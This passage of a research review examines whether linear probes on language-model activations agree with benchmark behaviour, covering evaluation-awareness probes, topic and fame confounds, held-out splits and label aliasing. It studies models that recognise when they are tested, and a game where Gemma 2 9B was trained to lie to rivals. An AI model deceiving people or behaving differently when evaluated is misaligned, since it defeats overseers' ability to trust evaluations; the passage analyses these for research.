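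The two measures need not agree from one model to the next. Across the models Nayan and colleagues studied, the probe's performance and the model's own accuracy on the chat transcripts had a rank correlation of −0.11, which is not significant.

Models also cite format when they explain their verdicts. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used another model to sort these explanations into types. Layout and artificial-looking details, such as mock websites, made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters and about 60% of those given by models near 12 billion. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, and these models are all small by current standards. Still, the pattern suggests larger models may depend less on format.

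Nayan and colleagues also reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), whose 400 relevant items are a mix of test questions and real user requests. The rewording cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the internal representation doesn't depend on format. If so, the probe and the model's answers don't share a format artifact, at least on these prompts.

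*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) separated the original SAD prompts with an AUROC of 0.993 by counting words, without using any model's activations. The test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, so words like "choices" identify them, while "write" and "me" identify the user requests. A word count could therefore do as well as a probe that scores 0.98, unless the rewording removed those cues. Scoring the word-count classifier on the reworded prompts would show whether it did.

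### Do matched prompts solve the problem?

Another way to control format is to train the probe on pairs of prompts that are identical apart from a few words. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote roughly 200 questions for the model about whether it is in a test, attached the answer "(A)" to one copy of each and "(B)" to the other, and averaged the difference in activations between the "yes" and "no" versions. The layout is the same within each pair, so the resulting direction can't come from a difference in layout between benchmarks and chats.

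They then scored the direction on the SAD prompts, which they had also used to choose the best layer. The AUROC was 0.816, well above what they got from prompt length (0.584) or the number of special characters (0.598), and they took this as evidence that the probe had found something meaningful. But they compared it with no other text features, and a classifier based on word counts does far better. Noël points out that this comparison is unfair, because the classifier learned from labelled SAD prompts and the probe didn't. Still, it shows that surface features separate the SAD prompts almost perfectly, so any direction that correlates with format will score well on them.

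The errors that Nguyen and colleagues describe fit this explanation. The probe misclassified some real user requests as tests, including small mathematical problems that look like benchmark items, such as finding the least common values in a list.

Heidari and colleagues also trained their probe on matched prompts and tested it on unmatched ones. The training set was 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair introduced by a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other by "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested the probe on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, against real conversations from the WildChat collection. They accept that the two sources differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on these features because the training pairs held them constant.

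Matching stops a probe from learning a layout difference in its training data, but the learned direction could still overlap with layout if the model associates the idea of an evaluator with the look of benchmark questions. One of the paper's results suggests that the probe responded to something besides evaluation. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging the probe's reading over all the tokens of a prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK from the middle layers onward. The direction still separated the two sources, but the opposite way round from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the benchmarks used to set the threshold. A direction that measured only evaluation shouldn't change sign between benchmarks.

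Noël tested how much the choice of matched wording matters, using six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as deployment. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing around identical task text gave 36 directions for each model. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. In that sense, the direction reflects the wording around the task more than the idea of evaluation.

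The choice of framing could even reverse how the probe's score changed with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. With the evaluation framing fixed, changing only the deployment framing moved it from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are very few, but each framing gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test items, and both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Anyone who compared such a score with benchmark results across models could therefore find agreement or disagreement depending on one introductory sentence.

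The test prompts add to the problem. Noël built control directions by randomly flipping the sign of each matched pair's difference, so that the average carried no information about evaluation. The AUROCs of these directions were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as those Manek published in 2026 for four Qwen2.5 models.

AI developers now report on evaluation awareness themselves. Heidari and colleagues cite documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and note that they use different metrics. An Anthropic system card (the report that a developer publishes alongside a model) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. How often a model says this is a behavioural measure. If a developer also reports a probe reading, agreement between the two measures means little unless the test prompts and the ordinary prompts had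 the same layout and came from the same sources.

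## Can the wording and topic of the questions drive both measures?

Questions with the same layout can still differ in topic, length, the kind of answer they need and the fame of the person or place they ask about. These differences affect how often a model is right. They also show up in its activations, because a model can hardly answer a question without representing what the question is about. So a probe can predict which questions a model gets right by detecting the kind of question, even if it detects nothing about whether the model has that particular answer.

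Suppose a model answers 90% of science questions and 40% of history questions correctly, and a benchmark has equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only the topic would predict the model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three main sources of such shortcuts in datasets that researchers use to predict models' factual errors. One is topic. In ParaRel, a set of factual questions covering 31 subject areas, Llama 3 8B was mostly right in some areas and mostly wrong in others. Another is the type of answer. On the Mintaka dataset, the same model got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer. This gap isn't surprising, since random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

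The remaining source is incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, the only correct answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong even though its answer is true. If this happens with many questions about people's fields of work, a probe can do well by predicting failure whenever it detects such a question.

### Words that give away the answer

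Text features can also indicate which answer is right. Researchers call these features annotation artifacts, because they often come from the habits of the people who write the items. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies of them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language.) In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues removed the part of each item that a solver needs, trained a model on the rest, and still got accuracy above chance. In 2019, Niven and Kao showed that BERT, an early language model, could use words like "not" to choose the right answers in a test of argument comprehension, but did poorly once they manipulated those words.

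Pacchiardi and colleagues checked whether newer benchmarks have the same weakness. They took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the words and word pairs in each prompt, or from statistics such as readability. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

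A classifier that is right 80% of the time, when chance accuracy is 50%, has a kappa of 0.6. Kappa exceeded 0.2, the usual threshold for small but detectable agreement, on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on a legal benchmark about corporate lobbying and on SpaceNLI, which is supposed to test spatial reasoning. Counting words involves no spatial reasoning, so a good score on SpaceNLI is possible without it.

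It is less clear whether language models use these cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues divided each test set into items that the classifier got right and items that it got wrong, then compared the accuracy of 44 language models on the two parts. They found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the items the classifier got right, but they call the result inconclusive because those items might be easier. A bias towards one answer could also explain the difference. If most of a benchmark's answers are "yes", the classifier will mostly be right on "yes" items, and any model that tends to answer "yes" will do better on those items without using the cues.

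Multiple-choice options can reveal the correct answer too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a classifier on the answer options, without the questions or images. The classifier scored 34% on SuperGPQA, where guessing gets 10%, and 51% on MMMU Pro, a visual benchmark with ten options per item.

Models that succeed from the answer options alone aren't necessarily exploiting a shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that when models reason aloud about the options without seeing the question, they often use strategies beyond simple cues. The measured effect of shortcuts on accuracy also depends on the definition of a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) found much higher accuracy on items that models can solve from the options alone. But when it also considered how the models had solved them, the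 items it flagged as having shortcuts had slightly lower accuracy than the rest.

Cues to the right answer matter most for probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the model and the probe can both use them. A probe trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly can use any cue to a question's difficulty, and such cues are probably more common.

### Does a probe add anything to the text of the question?

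One way to find out is to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, such as the classifier Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used in their trivia experiment. It used a separate embedding model from OpenAI to turn each question into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. The classifier had no access to the activations of the model under study, but it was trained on that model's graded answers, so it could learn which topics and question types the model tends to get wrong.

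They trained both the text-only baseline and the probe on TriviaQA, then tested them on other datasets without retraining. Each cell below gives the baseline's AUROC, then the probe's.

| Model | TriviaQA | Notable People | Cities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 / 0.804 | 0.630 / 0.722 | 0.663 / 0.732 | 0.558 / 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 / 0.826 | 0.583 / 0.708 | 0.672 / 0.880 | 0.573 / 0.499 |
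| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 / 0.758 | 0.723 / 0.800 | 0.708 / 0.842 | 0.584 / 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 / 0.735 | 0.709 / 0.825 | 0.663 / 0.879 | 0.576 / 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 / 0.796 | 0.673 / 0.760 | 0.710 / 0.880 | 0.559 / 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 / 0.734 | 0.623 / 0.680 | 0.682 / 0.840 | 0.598 / 0.578 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only baseline beat the probe in five of the six models. It did not in Llama 3.3 70B, but a more flexible baseline built from decision trees did, with an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.826. So on the trivia questions, the agreement between probe and behaviour could come entirely from the kinds of question involved. These results don't prove that it does, since the probe might reach a similar AUROC in a different way.

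The probe beat the text-only baseline on the new datasets Notable People and Cities in every model. This is evidence against the probe relying on cues specific to TriviaQA. Learning that the model usually fails on opera and usually succeeds on geography would not help on Notable People, where every question asks in the same wording when somebody was born, and only the person varies. The baseline seems to have depended more on such cues. In Llama 3.1 8B, the decision trees raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.852 to 0.896 but lowered it on Notable People from 0.630 to 0.560.

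Simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" gave the largest difference. The probes reached 0.78 to 0.86, while the text-only baseline did worse than chance in five of the six models. But the baseline had only ever seen trivia. A text classifier trained on sums could presumably learn that longer numbers are harder, so its failure here doesn't show that the text lacks the information. (A text-only baseline can mislead in other ways too, which a later section takes up.)

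The probe's advantage was less general than the paper suggests. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call the probe the strongest method on a dataset about Olympic medals, but for Qwen 2.5 7B they report 0.586 for the probe and 0.622 for the text. For Mistral 7B, the two were within a point of each other. Asking a model how confident it was mostly worked badly, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success on sums better (0.913) than the probe did (0.835).

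No method did well on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately, but that does not easily explain the good results on simple sums. Perhaps answering a sum like 5 plus 2 is closer to recall than to calculation, since a model must have seen it many times in training.

When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the smaller datasets, most of the resulting directions were nearly orthogonal to one another. The main exceptions were the directions for Cities and Notable People, which resembled each other and the one from TriviaQA. They take the near-orthogonality as a sign that some of the probes had learned features of one dataset that happened to go with correct answers.

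### Fame is a cue that travels

A probe's transfer to other datasets rules out cues that exist in only one dataset, but not a cue that is useful in all of them. Fame is the obvious candidate. Language models are trained on more text about famous people and places than about obscure ones, so a probe that detected fame would do well on questions about trivia, birth years and cities. It would help little on GSM8K, whose word problems are about made-up people such as "Natalia".

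The questions with extreme probe scores are consistent with topic driving both measures. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the highest scores for those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The question about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored very high, but the model's answer was wrong by ten years. The model was right about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith, whose questions scored low. The researchers interpret the probe's direction as representing confidence. But a model is presumably more confident about famous people, and this experiment doesn't separate confidence from fame.

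Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to more famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared Wikipedia page views with the probability 22 models assigned to each name, and the average rank correlation was 0.70. The models compute these probabilities, so public page-view counts predict a fair part of an internal measure.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), a small single-author preprint, measured familiarity and correctness on the same people. Four Polish models, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, answered one-sentence questions about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the models wrote anything, a probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. Name length explained only a little of this separation, with an AUROC of 0.61 to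 0.68. The signal also transferred between athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

Accuracy followed a different pattern and rose with model size. Under a strict grader, which required all five sampled answers to be right, the four models passed on 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. With a more lenient grader the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33, and some of the strict failures came from answers that hit a length limit. The smallest model had a nearly perfect internal signal of familiarity but did not pass the strict grader on any of the athletes.

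Differences in fame alone can make the two measures agree closely across items. Suppose we pool the famous and obscure athletes and assume that the 11-billion-parameter model got all of the obscure ones wrong. A probe that perfectly separated famous from obscure athletes, but carried no other information, would predict the model's 19 successes among the 84 athletes with an AUROC of 0.82, about as high as the best trivia probe achieved on its own dataset. Among the famous athletes alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

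Brzezinka also ran the comparison among only the famous athletes, where fame varies much less. In the largest model, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but the results were erratic, and in one case the probe did worse than probes can do on shuffled labels. The 0.93 is only suggestive because there were so few people in each group.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a larger study, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They put 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B and divided its errors into two kinds. Some errors come from a strong association in the training text. For example, a model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the text often links him to the city, and the same association would produce a right answer if the question were where he studied. Other errors are closer to guesses, such as naming a birthplace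 for somebody the model has never read about.

To tell the two apart, they blocked the model's access to the name while it produced its answer. If this changed the predicted next word a lot, the answer depended on associations with the name. They set the threshold for a large change at the average change for correct answers.

Methods that detect errors from internal signals worked well on the guesses, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On the errors that came from associations they managed only 0.48 to 0.69. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because the researchers sorted the errors by an internal property that correct answers share. The connection with fame is independent of that sorting, however:

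| Fame of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | Correct | Wrong, from an association | Wrong, a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Fame made correct answers about ten times as common, but it also made errors from associations more common. Excluding guesses, 14 of every 66 answers about famous subjects (21%) were wrong, compared with about one in six for obscure subjects. Fame therefore predicts well whether the model has anything to recall about a subject, but poorly whether what it recalls is true.

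The overall AUROC can hide a probe's poor performance on errors that weren't guesses, because about 84% of the model's errors were guesses. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on guesses and 0.60 on the other errors would have an overall AUROC of 0.85, which most readers would take to mean that the probe detects falsehood.

Fame doesn't affect every behavioural measure in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. As popularity rose, GPT-5.4 recalled a larger share of the facts (from 0.34 to 0.47), but a smaller share of what it stated was correct (from 0.69 to 0.62). Both figures rose for DeepSeek V3.2, and neither changed much for Llama 4 Scout. An internal measure that detected only fame would therefore correlate positively with GPT-5.4's recall but negatively with its precision.

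Familiarity, like the frequency of a fact in the training text, is more than an artifact, because a model can use it to decide whether to answer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), pushing the activations of Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction raised its refusal rate from 0.24 to 1.00, and pushing them the other way lowered it from 0.73 to zero. Whether fame is a shared artifact depends on the claim being tested. If a familiarity probe agrees with a trivia benchmark, that is fair evidence that the model can recall facts about well-known people. It is not good evidence that the model's activations show which of its answers are true, because fame alone can produce the same agreement.

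### How much is left after accounting for the question

Seo and colleagues tried to measure how much of a probe's performance comes from the question, using a metric they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They run each question through sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The AQE is this classifier's AUROC. Because sBERT is too small to hold much factual knowledge, they assume that it can represent a question's topic and type but nothing about what Llama knows. They subtract the AQE from the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own activations and treat the remainder as Llama's awareness of its own knowledge.

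On six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, where 0.5 would mean the question text was no help. For three of the datasets, the researchers then tested on topics that didn't appear in training. For Mintaka they also removed some types of question, so only ParaRel and Explain, which asks for longer descriptions of named things, show the effect of new topics alone.

| Dataset | AQE (text only) | Probe | Remainder |
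|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.8261 | 0.8876 | 0.0615 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.5755 | 0.7034 | 0.1279 |
| Explain | 0.6940 | 0.8468 | 0.1528 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.6189 | 0.6855 | 0.0666 |

The ParaRel probe scores 0.89, but a tiny encoder that has never seen Llama's activations comes fairly close. On new topics, the probe's score falls to 0.70 on ParaRel and from 0.85 to 0.69 on Explain. These drops are the most convincing part of the paper because they don't depend on how one defines awareness. On the new ParaRel topics, the probe does slightly worse than a simple output measure, Llama's confidence in its first token when told to answer in one word, which scores 0.73.

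The remainders are harder to interpret, because AUROCs don't add. Suppose the signal from the question and the signal from the model are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The best combination of the two then obeys

z(combined)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

where z converts an AUROC into standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. For the original ParaRel, 1.21² = 0.94² + 0.77², and 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78. In other words, a model-side signal good enough to reach 0.78 by itself would add only six points to a text classifier that is already at 0.83. On the new topics, the same calculation gives 0.69.

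The subtraction makes the model's contribution look twice as large on new topics, but this calculation makes it look smaller. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more information from the model when shortcuts are weak. Their ParaRel figures don't establish that, and on Explain the remainder shrinks even by their own method.

Fame is also a problem for the AQE. It is a property of the question, since it stays the same whichever model answers. But an encoder too small to store many facts is probably also bad at telling a famous footballer from an obscure one. Anything a probe gains from fame may therefore end up in the remainder and count as self-awareness.

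Other large models make a better comparison, since they encode who is famous but not what the model under study has learned. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict which questions a model answers correctly, using that model's own activations, other models' activations or text embeddings. On full test sets of factual questions, the model's own activations predicted only slightly better than text embeddings, and for two of the three models they did about as well as another model's activations. On mathematics they had no advantage.

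*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports something similar for models that judge answers directly. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, which the paper attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge of the answers. Much of what makes a question easy or hard seems to be common to many models. A probe that detects this shared difficulty can agree with a benchmark without measuring anything specific to the model under study.

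### What happens when the wording misleads

Another approach is to test a probe on questions whose wording points to the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent*, using requests that people might make to an AI agent with tools. They gave each request three labels, for whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks the agent to change something, such as by making a booking. They then trained linear probes to read these labels from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

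On 920 ordinary requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A bag-of-words model, which uses only the words and word pairs that occur in a request, got 83.3%. The misleading set contained 220 requests. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the agent needs to check a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On this set, accuracy fell to 60.5% for the probes and 38.6% for the bag-of-words model.

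The probes' lead over the bag of words doubled from 11 to 22 points, so they must use something besides individual words. But wording still affects them considerably, since they lost a third of their accuracy. The loss was uneven, with the probes right on 67% of misleading requests about whether something needs processing, where guessing gives 50%, and on 97% of those about whether the agent should change something. The label for change was probably easier because Choo and colleagues define it by the literal verbs in the request, so it partly describes the wording itself.

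The training data also contained a confound, because half of the requests came from a corpus in which some labels went with particular benchmarks, such as arithmetic with GSM8K. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, generate the other half in sets of eight, with each set covering every combination of labels in the same scenario. This should weaken the link between labels and benchmarks, but they acknowledge that it can't exclude every stylistic shortcut.

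Even a perfect probe result would show only that a model represents what a request demands, and a model can represent that a request needs arithmetic and then get the arithmetic wrong. The labels are the same for every model, and probe accuracy varied little across the four models in the study, from 92.5% to 94.8%. If requests that need outside information are harder, such a probe will also predict an agent's failures on a tool-use benchmark, just as a topic detector predicts failures in history. The paper's behavioural comparison doesn't measure whether models can carry out the requests either. Choo and colleagues asked the models only to name the three labels in words, and Llama 3.1 8B got all of them right 68.0% of the time.

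## What does a probe show when it was fitted or chosen on the benchmark's own items?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict a model's grades on 1,000 benchmark questions, then reports that the probe agrees with the benchmark on those questions. Training adjusted the probe's weights to produce that agreement, so it only shows that the training worked. Similarly, a thermometer calibrated against one that reads two degrees too high will match it and also read two degrees too high. A probe trained on benchmark grades likewise learns the benchmark's errors, including those caused by wrong answer keys.

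A probe's agreement with the labels on its training items shows nothing, because an activation usually contains more numbers than there are items. Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, and a linear probe with that many weights can almost always separate 1,000 items perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out items. How much this helps depends on how much those items differ from the training items.

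### When held-out items aren't new

The simplest failure is leakage, where some test items also appear in the training set. If a fifth of the test items do, a probe that has memorized those items and performs at chance on the rest will score about 60% on a balanced yes-or-no test, though it has learned nothing general. Removing exact copies solves this.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes on 11 sets of questions and included each question several times with its options in different orders. If they had divided these entries at random, nearly every question would have appeared in both the training and test sets. They appear to have kept each question's copies together, judging by the sizes of their sets. Their GSM8K test set has 10,552 entries, exactly eight for each of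 the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's official test set.

Even entirely new questions can share regularities with the training questions, and a search for duplicates won't find those. For example, in about half the questions in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". On the two parts of BBQ that Park and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B chose "undetermined" only 13% to 27% of the time and scored 60% to 68%. Probes trained to predict the right option chose it 38% to 51% of the time and scored 78% to 89%. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the right answer internally but tends to give a definite one. However, the probes were trained on thousands of labelled BBQ entries, while the model was given none. The probes could have learned that "undetermined" is often right on this benchmark, which is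 just as true of held-out BBQ questions.

### What the probe in LUMOS measures

*LUMOS* shows how much a careful held-out design can secure. It uses OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so the researchers could check which facts a model had seen. They trained a separate probe at every layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, and then scored the answers in a test set. The final figure therefore doesn't come from memorised test answers or from a lucky layer, provided that no question appears in more than one set. (The paper doesn't say how it divided the questions.)

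The 7-billion-parameter model had a probe score of 84% for people, places and other subjects that appear only once in the training data, but it answered only 54% of the questions about them correctly. The paper concludes that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express.

These two percentages are on different scales. The 84% is the average probability of correctness that the probe assigned to the correct answers. A probe that assigned 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same figure. The 54% is accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. *LUMOS* warns that its metrics are not directly comparable and mostly compares rankings instead, but its abstract sets the two figures side by side.

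Another of its measures allows a fairer comparison. SAPLMA, a classifier that also works on activations, scores all four options and picks the highest, so guessing again gets 25%. On the rare subjects, it was right 76% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 32-billion-parameter model, while the models themselves were right 54% and 68% of the time. So there does seem to be a gap, and it is smaller in the larger model.

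The gap does not necessarily consist of stored facts. *LUMOS* includes questions about events after OLMo 2's release, which the models can't have read about. The table compares those based on Wikipedia's coverage of current events with questions about web facts in the training data.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | SAPLMA's accuracy | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, facts in the training data | 70% | 83% | 83% |
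| 7B, later events | 48% | 67% | 81% |
| 13B, facts in the training data | 74% | 84% | 83% |
| 13B, later events | 53% | 75% | 83% |
| 32B, facts in the training data | 80% | 86% | 78% |
| 32B, later events | 61% | 75% | 83% |

The average probe score is about as high for events the models never read about as for facts they did, and in the largest model it is higher. The models' own accuracy on the later events is also far above 25%. Something other than memory of these events must be raising both measures. Older knowledge may be enough to answer some of the questions, as *LUMOS* acknowledges, and the wrong options may be easy to rule out. The internal and behavioural measures therefore agree here about facts the model can't have stored. They don't agree on RealTime QA, another set of later events, where the 7-billion-parameter model was right 25% of the time and its average probe score was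 42%.

The paper's main results look tidier because they come from a filtered set. The researchers put each question about later events to three models without the options, 11 times per model, and removed it if any answer was right. For the 32-billion model, the average probe score on current events then fell from 83% to 51%, and the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 44%. This makes it look as if the two measures agree that the model knows little about later events. But the filter chose questions that the models had failed, so it could lower both measures by itself. *LUMOS* acknowledges this selection bias and reports both sets. (Filtering had no such effect on RealTime QA, where the 7-billion model's probe score actually rose.)

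### When the true answer and the model's answer are the same label

Another problem is that when a model answers a question correctly in all 11 attempts, the correct answer in the *LUMOS* pair is also the only answer the model gave. A probe could succeed on that pair by detecting which answer the model tends to give, without representing truth at all.

This ambiguity exists wherever a model does well. If it answers 95 of 100 training questions correctly, the labels "the true answer" and "the answer the model will give" differ on only five. A probe that tracked the model's answer would be 95% accurate at predicting the truth. If the model gets all 100 right, the labels are identical and the training data can't show which one the probe learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a game designed to make the labels differ.

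In the game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, either 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give allies the true value and rivals the other one.

| Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation, then trained probes to predict the true value from its activations. The model answers with a letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

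A probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for predicting the truth on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse. Since the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, the same probe predicts the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. Its training data fitted the truth and the prescribed answer equally well, because the two match on ally trials. The low score therefore need not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth.

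A probe trained on both ally and rival trials predicted the true value with an AUROC of 1.000, so the truth was still readable. This probe had about twice as many training examples (700 against 350), and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the true value, probes trained on ally trials tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in the models that lied consistently, such probes often tracked the truth in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

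The probe that reads the truth may simply be reading a copy of the secret value, since the prompt states it and the probe could read it by layer 4. Jayabahu therefore made another version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In that version, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But the model in this version was instructed to lie, because three attempts to teach it to lie with reinforcement learning had failed.

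A probe can also read a value that the model doesn't use. When Jayabahu added the probe's direction to the activations of the model that always lied, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Refitting the probe for every comparison

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt, model or training stage and compare the results. Jayabahu tested how this affects the comparison by giving Llama 3.1 8B fifteen instructions about deceiving rivals, without changing the model's weights. Probes trained separately on the ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that some instructions invert the model's representation of truth.

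Jayabahu then trained one probe under a default instruction and applied it unchanged to the other 14 instructions. Its AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, this frozen probe and the newly trained one were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the new one scored 0.080. Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal this difference because the two labels agreed on every held-out item, as they had on the training items.

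A frozen probe can fail on a new task even though the information is there, because the model represents the task differently. When Jayabahu moved frozen probes from the original game to the version with the comparison, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on that version reached 1.000.

### Separate probes for knowledge and prediction

On ordinary benchmarks, the correct option and the model's choice differ whenever the model gets an item wrong. Park and colleagues used this difference to train two probes on the same activations, a knowledge probe that predicts the correct option and a prediction probe that predicts the option the model would choose. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B.

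| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's accuracy | Probe and model chose the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 78.8% | 79.0% | 95.9% |
| GSM8K (multiple-choice) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 60.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 61.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the knowledge probe made almost the same mistakes as the model. The two gave different answers on only 1.5% of items. Because their accuracies were equal, the probe was right and the model wrong on at most half of those, or 0.75% of all items. The model was wrong on 9.1% of items, so the probe was right on at most about 8% of the model's errors. The model may have lacked the answers to the questions it got wrong, or the probe may have learned to predict the model's choice, since that choice and the correct answer were probably the same on about nine out of ten training items.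 In either case, the probe's 98.5% match with the model's answers doesn't independently confirm the model's benchmark score.

The result is different on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The same arithmetic implies that the probe found the right answer for between 52% and 72% of the model's errors, so it can't merely have predicted the model's choice. Park and colleagues conclude that models often encode correct answers that they don't give. As with BBQ, though, the probe was trained on data from the benchmark and the model wasn't. If the right options in TruthfulQA tend to resemble one another, the probe could have learned that pattern. A text-only baseline trained on the same items would help distinguish these explanations.

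Park and colleagues also edited the model's activations while it answered, so that the prediction probe's reading matched the knowledge probe's. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. Because the edit feeds the probe's output back into the model, it passes on anything the probe learned, including regularities of the benchmark. Probes from one benchmark mostly had limited success on another. On open-ended questions, which have no options to recognise, the same kind of edit raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%, which is modest evidence that the effect is more general than a multiple-choice habit.

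The GSM8K results show how two measures can support the same wrong conclusion. The model scored 47.8% and the knowledge probe 50.3%, which might suggest that Qwen can solve about half of the problems. When the questions were open-ended, it solved 91.6%, presumably because it could write out its working, whereas the multiple-choice prompt required an option straight away. The probe read the activations at that same point, so it was limited in the same way.

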